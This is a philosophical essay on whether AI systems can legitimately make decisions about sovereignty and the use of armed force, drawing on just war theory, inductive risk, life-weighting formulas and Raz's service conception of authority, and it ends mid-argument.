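# Whether AI systems can legitimately decide questions of sovereignty and armed force

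## The decisions in question and what legitimacy means

A state decides who belongs to it, which institutions govern it, what armed forces it keeps, whom those forces protect and when they fight. Governments have long used maps, censuses, spies and staff officers to help make these decisions, and since the Cold War they have also used computers. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work people once thought needed human intelligence, can now help so much that philosophers, lawyers and soldiers argue over how much of the decision-making a machine could properly take over. They argue about whether the machine would decide well and whether its decisions would be legitimate, meaning that someone would have the moral standing to impose them on other people.

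Suppose a duty officer wakes the president of a small country at three in the morning. A warning system that analyses satellite pictures, radio traffic and the movement of fuel trucks across the border estimates an 87 per cent chance that the neighbouring state will attack before dawn. An attack would destroy most of her air force on the ground. She has about eight minutes to decide whether to strike first, get the aircraft into the air, telephone the neighbouring state's leader or do nothing. She cannot check the pictures herself, and the officer cannot explain how the system reached its estimate.

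The president is invented, but real officers have been in similar positions. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of an American missile launch, correctly judged it false, and chose not to alert his superiors. Early-warning systems are still semi-automated, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and the United States has to decide how to bring AI into them as it modernises its nuclear command and communications.

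### Four families of decision

The president's options in her eight minutes depend on decisions other people made years before, when they drew the border and wrote the constitution that leaves the choice to her and not to parliament. Those were decisions about political structure, which include decisions about borders, citizenship, constitutions and the division of seats and powers. They settle where sovereignty lies, that is, which community has the recognised right to govern a territory and its people without outside command. Because they also determine who the public is, a government cannot simply ask the public to settle them.

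Her predecessors also chose the size and form of the armed forces, including whether to use conscripts or volunteers and which weapons to give them. A state that never bought bombers has no first strike to consider. A ministry then made a security allocation, which means it divided troops, money, patrols and protection among places, people and threats. If it put every aircraft at one base near the frontier, that choice is why eight minutes matter so much, and it also left another region without cover so that the base could be protected.

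The president herself must decide whether to resort to force, that is, to begin armed conflict. How a state fights after that is a separate matter, and it has received most of the attention. For instance, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) examines lethal decisions by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected the earlier stage, when leaders decide whether to fight at all.

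The families differ in how well anyone can check a machine's work. The effects of a bad patrol roster show up in next month's figures, and the ministry can change the roster. But once the president's aircraft have bombed the neighbour's airfields in a first strike, it may be impossible to test the forecast that the neighbour meant to attack. A program could therefore build up a measurable record in some kinds of security allocation and have almost none in the resort to force. Decisions about political structure leave time for argument, often years, but their results take a generation to appear and people disagree about whether they are good.

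### Degrees of machine involvement

Software can be involved in any of these decisions to one of four degrees. The lowest is supplying information, as the president's warning system does when it only reports a probability. Even this can be dangerous. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a special operations analyst had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding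 as a standard intelligence report, and officers treated it as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. The account rests on unnamed sources, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. If the account is right, a machine's mistake came close to starting a fight between nuclear powers even though people made every choice.

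At the next degree, the software makes recommendations. The president's screen now reads "launch the aircraft", or ranks her four options. Engineers call a program of either kind a decision-support system, meaning that it supplies predictions, options or recommendations to a human who makes the final decision. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, a survey of AI in warfare in the Russian magazine Эксперт (2026), gives the example of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intercepts, marks possible targets on a digital map and leaves the decision to strike to an operator. Nobody is obliged to obey a recommendation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert's judgement gives people reasons to believe something, which they may take or leave, while theorists usually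 hold that a political authority's directive gives them reasons to act. Whether a machine's output could ever give people reasons to act in the way a directive does is a question about authority, the power to give others a duty to comply.

A system can also act unless a human vetoes the action. The warning system drafts an order to launch the aircraft and sends it at six minutes past three unless the president cancels it. A recommendation would lapse if she didn't respond, but this order goes out even if she sleeps through the telephone call. People often describe both arrangements as keeping a "human in the loop", but strictly, the term means that no action is taken until a person approves it, which is true only of the recommendation.

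Finally, a system can act alone. The main example in this field is automated self-defence, in which a government authorises a system in advance to detect an attack and respond with force without further approval. Erskine and Miller mention automated replies to cyber attacks, and encounters between uncrewed vessels or aircraft that could escalate without anyone intending it. Machines already act alone on narrower tasks. The magazine Эксперт cites a Reuters report that Ukrainian forces use drones that track a chosen target with an onboard camera and keep steering towards it after the radio link fails. The magazine distinguishes steering to a target from choosing it, which matters because a drone can be fully autonomous in steering even when a person chose the target.

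The degree depends on how people arrange to use a program, so the same forecasting software could serve at any of the four degrees. Even at the highest, people remain answerable for having set up the arrangement, because delegation means giving another person or system the power to decide within stated limits while staying responsible for the result.

Four families and four degrees make sixteen combinations, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. Someone could, without contradiction, let a program block a cyber attack on its own, accept its advice on where to station ambulances and border guards, and exclude it entirely from decisions about who counts as a citizen.

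### Three kinds of system

People use the phrase "automated decision" for at least three kinds of software, and the president should ask which kind produced her 87 per cent.

A fixed formula is a rule that people write and a computer carries out, such as "Raise the alert if more than thirty battalions are within 50 kilometres of the border" or a rule that gives each province seats in parliament in proportion to its population. Anyone who has the inputs can check the result by hand, and anyone who dislikes the rule can see exactly what to object to. But a formula takes no account of anything people left out of it, so the border rule would raise the alert even if forty battalions were there for flood relief.

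With a predictive classifier, nobody writes the rule. Engineers give a learning program many past cases, each with its outcome (an attack followed, or it did not), and the program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new case it returns a score. Testers can measure how often it errs on cases that played no part in the training, which is a real advantage, but wars are rare and rarity distorts the meaning of an alarm. Imagine a very good classifier, one that catches 95 per cent of coming attacks and raises a false alarm in only 2 per cent of quiet weeks. Imagine also that an attack follows one week in a thousand. Then the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

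(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045,

or under 5 per cent. In a thousand weeks the system would give about one true alarm and twenty false ones. A score of 87 from a program that ignores this does not mean an 87 per cent chance of attack.

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Erskine and Miller stress that the model produces probable text, which sometimes corresponds to reality, and that nothing in this process aims at truth. This is a fair account of the basic mechanism, but it understates current products, which developers train further on problems with checkable answers and connect to databases and search tools. Still, the output is prose, which comes without an error rate. A model could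 give the president fluent reasons for 87 per cent and, if the officer rephrased the question, equally fluent reasons for 40.

Working systems mix all three. A classifier scores the satellite pictures, a formula triggers an alarm when the score passes a limit, and a language model writes the paragraph that the president reads.

### Present military use

Armed forces already use AI widely, though mostly for tasks other than deciding whether to go to war. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work, and that nuclear uses were clearly a lower priority. They said the most notable recent uses were intelligence analysis and planning in the operations in Iran. Some of this work involves commercial chatbots. Desmarais (2026), in *AI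 on the battlefield*, relays media reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract when the company refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and turned to OpenAI. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give AI tools to roughly 3 million military and civilian staff, according to Ynetnews, in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

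The scale is clearest in targeting. Keating reports that Maven made it possible for American forces to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Maven's role in that strike remains disputed. Keating thinks outdated data was the likely cause. The Decoder, in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, cites a Los Angeles Times account that investigators found a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information. Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was on course to crowd out human decision-making in war, as dpa-AFX reported in *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*.

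There is little public information about AI's role in decisions to resort to force. Erskine and Miller wrote in January 2026 that AI contributes to these decisions indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They called a more direct role speculative but expected it soon. They also cited reports that contractors had tested programs for predicting an adversary's attacks. No state has announced that it allows a machine to decide to go to war, but this is weak evidence about what governments have tried, because they deliberate about war in secret.

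### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Suppose now that a colonel at the border runs the same warning program as the president, thinks she is too timid, and bombs the neighbour's airfield on his own order. Captured documents later show that he was correct, because the neighbour was an hour from attacking. Crowds in the capital cheer him, so the public accepts what he did. But he broke the law, and he had no standing to begin a war in anyone's name. If a junta had already decreed that colonels could start wars, his strike would have been legal, but no more legitimate if the junta itself had no right to rule. A parliament that debates the warning, votes lawfully to wait, and loses its air force hours later has made the wrong decision, though it acted legitimately and legally.

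Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the fullest account of why automated systems invite confusion about legitimacy. They discuss software that helps decide bail, school admissions or job applications, but their analysis also applies to sovereignty and armed force. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who may hold a power from how that person uses it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how a power is used, so they do not show that its holder was entitled to it. In their example, someone may be a far better investor than a spendthrift friend and still have no right to take over the friend's bank account.

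The comparison is strongest for choices that a person is entitled to get wrong. National defence is less obviously such a choice, since the president's mistake affects millions of others, and someone who thinks results confer legitimacy could object on that ground. Stone and Mittelstadt do accept that results count for something. They give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime was illegitimate but preventing murder was reason enough for it to enforce the law against murder. A defender of the colonel might similarly argue that the strike was justified on balance, but the complaint about the colonel's standing would remain.

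Public acceptance is harder to distinguish from legitimacy, because many social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. This usage goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a system of authority rests on people's belief in it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, ask whether it is fair to deploy a given system at all, and they tie this to an institution's need for people to believe that it broadly shares their values. No institution lasts long without people's belief in it, but that belief can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt recall that Enron and Volkswagen were considered upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect belief to be an even worse guide where software is involved, because computers look objective and their owners often keep the workings private. In a war room, official secrecy adds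 to these problems.

### Where legitimacy might come from

Philosophers have looked for the source of legitimacy mainly in consent, in fair procedure and in good results.

On the consent view, power over a person is legitimate if that person agreed to it. The agreement has to be informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that automated systems often fail on both counts, because people cannot see how the systems work and often have no reasonable way to avoid them. They think consent can at best make low-stakes uses legitimate. The president's citizens cannot choose another air defence system, though they may have consented to hers indirectly by electing the people who bought it. The neighbour's citizens have not consented to it even indirectly.

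In theories of fair procedure, a decision's legitimacy depends on how it was made. In the democratic version, a decision may bind even those who voted against it, because each citizen had equal influence and nobody ruled over the rest. John Rawls's version requires a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously hopeful about the democratic version for automated systems. Under that version, the relevant questions about the president's warning system would be who approved the software, who can inspect it and who can have it withdrawn. But a fair vote can produce a dreadful decision, and the people being bombed may have had no vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* lists as an open question whether democratic legitimacy depends on procedure alone or also on the quality of its results.

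The results view holds that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative would. Stone and Mittelstadt associate it with philosophers including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson. It is the view most open to letting machines decide, since a program that reliably outperformed every president and parliament would have the better claim to do so. Besides facing the objection about the friend's bank account, the view needs agreement on which results are good. A program that counts only the dead on the president's side could rank her four options differently from one that also counts the neighbour's dead.

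## Where value judgements enter the calculation

Whether to count the neighbour's dead is a value judgement, which means it depends on what matters and how much, and evidence alone cannot settle it. Most of the value judgements in a warning system are harder to spot, and some come before the program makes any predictions.

Before the president's classifier could learn from past crises, analysts had to label each one "attack" or "no attack". They had to decide, for example, whether a naval blockade or a border skirmish that killed six soldiers counted as an attack. An analyst who fears a surprise attack more than a needless war will tend to label doubtful cases as attacks, and a classifier trained on those labels will raise more alarms.

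Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a case of this kind from toxicology. In 1978 researchers at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for cancer. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers. A pathologist re-read those slides for the American environmental regulator in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different tumour counts, and the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes. Calling every borderline slide harmless risks leaving the public exposed to a poison, while calling every one cancerous risks burdening industry needlessly. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved this problem, because signs of liver poisoning revealed the higher doses. Officials who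 saw only the final counts could not tell which way a pathologist had leaned, and the president likewise cannot tell how her analysts resolved the blurred photographs of fuel trucks.

### A threshold for striking first

To turn a probability into a recommendation, the program needs an objective function, the formula that determines which outcomes count as better. Suppose the objective is to minimise expected harm. Let p be the probability that the neighbour will attack. Let L be the harm a first strike prevents if the attack is real, minus the harm the strike itself does. Let C be the harm a strike causes if no attack was coming.

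If the president holds back, she suffers an avoidable loss of L with probability p, so her expected loss is pL. If she strikes, she does needless harm of C with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Striking is the less harmful choice when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

Suppose p is 0.4. If a needless strike does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 4, the threshold is 0.2 and she should strike. If a needless strike does 9 units of harm and a justified one prevents 1, the threshold is 0.9 and she should not strike, even at the 87 per cent shown on her screen. The evidence about the neighbour is the same in both cases. Better satellites would improve the estimate of p, but they would do little to help her judge how bad it is to bomb a country that was not going to attack.

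The threshold also sets how many needless strikes the president will accept for each real attack she prevents. At 0.2, she accepts up to four. At 0.9, she accepts at most one for every nine real attacks prevented. Few politicians would defend either ratio in public, but any rule of this form contains one. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes this point about automated decisions in general, deriving the best threshold from a degree of confidence and the values a decision-maker puts on four outcomes, two right and two wrong. L and C are differences between those values.

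Somebody also has to decide which harms L and C include. They could count only deaths, or also wrecked airfields, refugees and the damage to the rule that states do not attack one another. Their values also depend on the period assessed. Suppose, as in the first case, that over the first week a needless strike does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 4. Over ten years a needless strike might also bring reprisals, an arms race and a neighbour that now wants war, so that C rises to 9 while L stays at 4. The threshold becomes 9/13, or about 0.69, and at p = 0.4 the recommendation changes from striking to holding. Forecasts get worse with time, which is a factual reason to give distant harms less weight. But an analyst who stops counting after a week because the commission asked for a one-week assessment has made a value judgement, probably without noticing.

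Law and just war theory, the traditional theory of when it is morally permissible to go to war and how to fight, may forbid the strike in both original cases. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that just war theory does not permit a war simply because it would have the best consequences. A war also needs a just cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide, a competent authority to declare it, and a right intention. At p = 0.4 the neighbour probably was not going to attack, so the president may have no aggression to resist, even if the expected consequences favour a strike. The United Nations Charter likewise prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may defend itself before it is attacked. A critic of opinion research at the academic blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2019) objected to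 a survey that asked Americans to weigh the strategic gains of a preventive strike on North Korea against the likely casualties, because the strike would violate the Charter.

### How much evidence is enough

An older argument about science applies to the strike threshold. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The argument that science needs value judgements to deal with this risk is called the argument from inductive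 risk.

The scientist, or the warning system, could report only the probability and leave the value judgements to the president, who, unlike the program, was elected to make them. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 87 per cent already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 87 per cent, so the problem returns. But a forecaster can state a degree of confidence without accepting anything in the sense that a drug regulator accepts that a drug is safe. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but rebuilds his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must report results. For example, a warning centre that has to choose between green, amber and red needs a probability at which amber becomes red, and that number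 depends on which mistake is worse.

Judging by the liver slides, I think Douglas has a better answer to the objection. Before anyone can report a probability, people have already chosen methods, classified doubtful data and adopted background assumptions. Each choice carries a risk of error with consequences for other people, and no one can tell from the final number how it was made. The president can apply her own threshold to the 87 per cent, but she cannot undo the judgements already made in calculating it.

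Some of these choices concern the balance between missed threats and false alarms. *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (2020) argues that no technological advance can remove the need to choose a balance. Its security example is SKYNET, a program the American National Security Agency used to assess people in Pakistan for links to terrorism. A leak showed false-positive rates between 0.008 and 0.18 per cent, or between 80 and 1,800 people wrongly flagged for every million innocent people screened. A more accurate system can reduce both kinds of error at once, as Douglas notes of larger animal studies, but its operators still have to choose how to balance them.

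Governments face inductive risk again when they decide whether a program is good enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes and did poorly. Officials who wrongly conclude from such scores that lives are unpredictable may give up a tool that would have made policy more effective and consistent. The opposite error may lead them to spend public money on a program that harms the people it should help. A defence ministry testing a war-forecasting program could make the same two errors, and it would have far fewer cases to test the program on.

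### Whose lives count, and for how much

Suppose now that war has come and the president has to take a fortified town. A planning program offers two options. Under option A her air force bombs the town, and 100 of her soldiers and 2,000 foreign civilians die. Under option B her infantry goes from house to house, and 500 of her soldiers and 500 foreign civilians die. Let w be the weight of a foreign civilian's life when the life of one of her own soldiers counts as 1. Then

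harm of A = 100 + 2,000w

harm of B = 500 + 500w

Option A does less harm only when 1,500w is less than 400, which means w must be below 4/15, or about 0.27. If every life counts equally, A's total is 2,100 and B's is 1,000, so B is better. If a foreign life counts for a tenth of a domestic one, A's total is 300 and B's is 550, so A is better. Leaving foreign civilians out of the calculation sets w to zero. Any program that minimises this total and recommends A has used a weight below 0.27, even if nobody remembers choosing one.

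International law does not supply the number. It requires soldiers to take "constant care" to spare civilians, but Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) write in *Inconstant Care* that what this demands is unclear and contested. *Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (2012) examines almost the same choice the president faces, between an air attack that kills more enemy civilians and a ground assault that kills more of the attacker's soldiers. It discusses whether the legal principle of proportionality obliges the attacker to risk its soldiers' lives at all, and whether any such duty is absolute.

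Philosophers also disagree about how much risk soldiers should take to spare civilians. In The New York Review of Books in 2009, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, argued that a state has special duties to its citizens and to everyone else under its effective control. They said a conscript is a citizen in uniform, and the state owes him a justification for risking his life. In their view, once an army had made effective efforts to warn civilians in territory it did not control, it had no justification for endangering its troops to spare those who stayed. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that some people always stay because they are old, ill or have nowhere to go, so telephone warnings are not enough. They accepted that a state may risk soldiers to rescue its own citizens without doing the same for foreigners. But they argued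 that when soldiers attack and impose risks on civilians, the civilians' citizenship is irrelevant.

McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, challenged the basis of Kasher and Yadlin's argument. Suppose a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a special duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty does not give him permission to hurt them. McMahan argued that a state's duty to protect its soldiers likewise cannot permit them to shift their risks onto foreign civilians. He added that Kasher and Yadlin's view would give Israeli soldiers a priority that Palestinian fighters could never have, however just their cause, because the Palestinians had no state to owe them protection.

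I find it hard to see how any single value of w could represent this dispute.

The weight combines two comparisons, one between compatriots and foreigners and one between soldiers and civilians, but someone could favour compatriots and still think soldiers should bear more of the danger. McMahan also points out that nobody in the debate claims a soldier's life is less precious than a civilian's. The formula has no term for what the two sides disagree about, which is who may impose a risk on whom.

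### Values without a common scale

The formula also works only if everything at stake can be measured on one scale. Two values are incommensurable if they cannot be ranked by a common measure, and philosophers such as Joseph Raz have argued that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Suppose the president can surrender a province peacefully or lose 3,000 lives defending its self-government, and after long thought she cannot rank the two options. If they were equally good, a plan that defended the province with the loss of 2,990 lives would be better than surrender. If she still cannot rank that plan against surrender, the original two options were not equally good.

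A choice the president makes under pressure does not show that the reasons favoured it, even if, as a sceptic would answer, she has to choose anyway and her choice will reveal a rate of exchange between lives and self-government. The same is true of a program's choice, and a designer who makes the program always return a single best option has decided how it chooses when the reasons do not settle the matter. A more transparent design would report the range of weights over which each option is best. For the fortified town, it would report that B is better if a foreign life counts for more than 0.27 of a domestic one, and leave the president to judge whether it does.

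Other values work as constraints, which rule out trade-offs altogether. Just war theory forbids soldiers to target civilians even when doing so would have the best outcome. An engineer can represent this by deleting every option that targets civilians before the program compares the rest. But the evidence will rarely establish with certainty whether a building is a barracks or a school, so someone has to decide how probable it must be that an option targets civilians before the program deletes it. This is the problem of inductive risk again. Many people also think that a constraint may be broken when the alternative is a large enough catastrophe, and if the program allows for this, someone has to decide how large the catastrophe must be.

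### Learned, averaged and extrapolated values

Instead of choosing the weights themselves, engineers could have a program learn them from people's choices. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* describes survey experiments from August 2014 that suggest what the program would learn from Americans. Respondents chose between an artillery strike that would kill 200 Afghan civilians and a house-to-house assault that would kill no civilians but some American soldiers. When the assault would kill 5 soldiers, 50.5 per cent preferred it. When it would kill 50, nearly three-quarters preferred the artillery. If respondents weighed lives as the formula does, they would prefer the assault in the first case only if w was above 5/200, or 0.025, and in the second only if w was above 0.25. On that assumption, about half gave an Afghan civilian less than a fortieth of an American soldier's weight, and nearly three-quarters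 had a weight low enough to pick option A.

The respondents may have been thinking of other things, such as doubts about the casualty estimates, and the critic at Lawyers, Guns & Money thinks researchers misread a related survey about bombing an Iranian city. But even if researchers interpreted the answers perfectly, it would still be unclear whose choices the program should learn from. None of the surveys asked the Afghan villagers, and Dill and colleagues found that Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to prefer protecting their own troops to sparing foreign civilians. They linked this to stronger nationalism and to a belief that Israeli soldiers do not consent to the risk.

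People's choices can also conflict with their own moral views. According to *Weighing Lives in War*, many Americans recognise that valuing compatriots' lives far above foreign ones is morally problematic, but choose to do so anyway. An engineer therefore has to decide whether a program should learn from people's choices, and copy this preference, or from their stated principles, and correct it.

Language models already absorb something like weights from the text and feedback used in their training. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) used models' choices to calculate how many units of one good the models would exchange for another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Engineers probably did not intend this order, which is also the reverse of the bias in the American surveys.

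The weights also change with the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, first as a bare question and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and rankings within the human life category were among the least stable. A shift of that size would raise a weight of 0.2 to 0.49, which is enough to change the recommendation for the fortified town from A to B. Trhlik and colleagues did not test military settings, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Greater capability does not obviously reduce the variation, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only frontier-scale model of the five,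 varied most.

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty suggest averaging over moral theories: multiply each theory's probability of being correct by the value it assigns to each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The result depends on how values are compared across theories. Suppose the president gives even odds to an egalitarian theory, on which all lives count equally, and a patriotic theory, on which a foreign life counts for a tenth of a domestic one. If a soldier's life has the same value in both theories, then, measured in soldiers' lives, B is better by 1,100 on the egalitarian theory and A is better by 250 on the patriotic theory, so B has the higher total. If a foreign life has the same value in both instead, a soldier's life is worth ten times as much in the patriotic theory as in the egalitarian one. A is then better by 2,500 on the patriotic theory and has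 the higher total.

Both scales represent the two theories accurately, and neither theory determines which scale is right. On the first scale, B wins if the president gives the egalitarian theory more than about a 19 per cent chance of being correct. On the second, that chance must be more than 69 per cent. Theories with absolute constraints are even harder to include. If breaking a constraint counts as infinitely bad, a theory with a 1 per cent chance of being correct determines every decision. If it counts as finitely bad, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, so the constraint is no longer absolute. Averaging over people's rankings avoids the problem of scale but can produce voting cycles, a known problem in constitutional design.

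In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a more ambitious method called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes converged. This addresses a weakness of learning from choices. The Americans who thought their own preference for compatriots morally problematic might drop it on reflection, and the method would use their revised preferences.

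If an AI decides by extrapolating people's wishes, somebody must still choose whose wishes to extrapolate, whether to include the neighbouring country's citizens, and what counts as an improvement in a person. A patriot who spends ten years reading moral philosophy may become a cosmopolitan, but he might call that a corruption of his values, and a designer who treats it as progress has taken a side. The method also depends on convergence, and two nations with rival claims to the same province may never converge. The AI then needs a default, such as leaving the border where it is, which favours whichever nation now holds the land. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation yet, so nobody could check a program's claim to have done it.

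### What a stated formula exposes

Human leaders make all of these judgements too, usually without stating them. McMahan's example is NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999. The deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia had been a political liability for the Clinton administration, so it gave almost absolute priority to avoiding American casualties. NATO's pilots flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, and none of the intervening forces died. But the pilots hit their targets less accurately from that height, and McMahan concludes that NATO killed more civilians than it would have if it had accepted greater risks, including some of the Albanians it had come to protect. By choosing that altitude, NATO in effect set a very low value of w without any official having to defend a number.

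If a planning program had contained the line "w = 0.05", a member of parliament could have read it and asked why. Rudner argued similarly that scientists who refuse to notice their value decisions still make them, but haphazardly, and that objectivity requires being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains. This is a serious argument for formulas, and it counts against anyone who rejects a program because it assigns a value to lives but accepts a general who does so by habit.

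The argument works only for a formula that people can read and are allowed to see. A trained classifier or language model has no line containing w, so outsiders have to infer the weighting from its behaviour, as Trhlik and colleagues did. Governments also have a strong reason to keep a strike threshold secret. If the neighbour learned that the president's program recommends a strike at 0.2, it would have an incentive to attack first whenever a crisis pushed the estimate towards that figure.

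## Whether a machine's decision can have authority over people

Suppose the president's parliament has read the whole warning program, debated w and the strike threshold, and voted for values that most members accept. Suppose also that the program forecasts attacks better than any minister or general in the country. One night it orders a reservist to leave his family and report to a barracks near the frontier. The accuracy of its forecasts gives him a reason to believe that the army needs him there. If the program also had authority over him, he would have a duty to go because it ordered him to, even if he suspected that it was wrong.

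### Obeying the better judge

Joseph Raz's account of authority is the most favourable to the program. He called it the service conception because he thought authorities exist to serve the people they direct. In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss it alongside theories that a decision is legitimate when it matches the moral facts.

Raz begins with the reasons people already have. The reservist has reasons to protect his family, to do his share in defending the country and to stay out of a needless war. An order should rest on reasons like these, not merely on the ministry's convenience. It has authority over him if he would probably act on his reasons better by obeying it than by working out for himself what they require. The order then replaces his own weighing of those reasons. He should not add it to them as one more consideration,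 because whoever issued it has already weighed them, and he would be counting them twice.

A well-designed program could meet these demands. It has information about the fuel trucks that the reservist lacks, and its designers can give it an objective function that covers the harms he has reason to care about. But if they leave out deaths on the neighbour's side, the argument for the program's authority fails. The reservist has reason not to help kill people for nothing, and a program that ignores this is following somebody else's reasons, however accurate its forecasts are.

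Replacing one's own judgement entirely may seem excessive, but some arithmetic supports it. Suppose the president and the program each judge the same 100 crises, in which the right answer was either to mobilise or to wait. Both are right in 60 and both are wrong in 5. The program alone is right in 25, and the president alone is right in 10. The program therefore scores 85 and the president 70. If she always obeys it, she also scores 85. If she treats its answer as advice, and in the 35 disagreements follows her own view half the time with no knack for choosing which half, she can expect

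60 + 12.5 + 5 = 77.5.

Overriding the program improves the president's score only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. She is right in 10 of the 35 disagreements, or 29 per cent. If she could recognise those ten cases and override the program only in them, she would score 95, but feeling certain is not enough to identify them.

On this view, authority also varies from person to person. Raz's example was a pharmacologist, who may know more about drug safety than the government does and so may not be subject to its authority on that question, although her neighbours are. Similarly, the program might have authority over the reservist but not over a retired general who spent thirty years on that frontier.

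Raz also held that only something able to communicate with people can have authority over them, and that a directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what those people should do. A language model can communicate, but it is doubtful that its output is anyone's view. A defender of the program can avoid this difficulty by proposing that the government adopt each of the program's answers as its own order. The authority then belongs to the government, which has delegated the work and remains answerable for it.

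It is harder to show that the program really is the better judge. The 100 crises came with a list of right answers, but nobody has such a list for surprise attacks, and people disagree about the right answers to questions of value. Rubel and colleagues report a related objection by the philosopher Fabienne Peter, that legitimacy can settle an argument about what to do, even for a while, only if it involves the attitudes of at least some citizens. On her view, moral facts can therefore matter to politics only through people's beliefs about them. A program that was in fact the better judge would not settle the argument if nobody had grounds to trust it.

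### Matters to decide for oneself

Raz also required that the matter be one on which it is better to act rightly than to decide for oneself. A matchmaking program might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but she would still have good reason to choose her own. Few people feel this way about an air-raid siren, because they want to be in the shelter and would gain nothing by estimating the bombers' course themselves.

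Decisions about sovereignty and force fall at both ends of this range. Suppose a province votes for independence after an economic model has correctly forecast that independence will make its people poorer. Many of them would say that the point was to govern themselves, and that a correct answer from outside could not have replaced the vote. The timing of a mobilisation is closer to the siren. The reservist's own case is somewhere in between, since many countries with conscription let people refuse to kill on grounds of conscience, which suggests that they regard the decision to kill as partly each person's own.

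The condition is harder to apply to a whole people than to one person. A voter on the losing side of the independence referendum has not decided for himself in the way the bride has, because the majority decided for him. A defender of the program could ask why being overruled by two million neighbours is any better than being overruled by an accurate forecast. Answering that requires an explanation of how being outvoted differs from being overruled in other ways, which Raz's account does not provide.

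### Estlund on experts and bosses

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, argued against rule by the wise. He granted that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he considered it a fallacy to infer that they should therefore rule, because a person can be right and still be unable to say what made him the boss.

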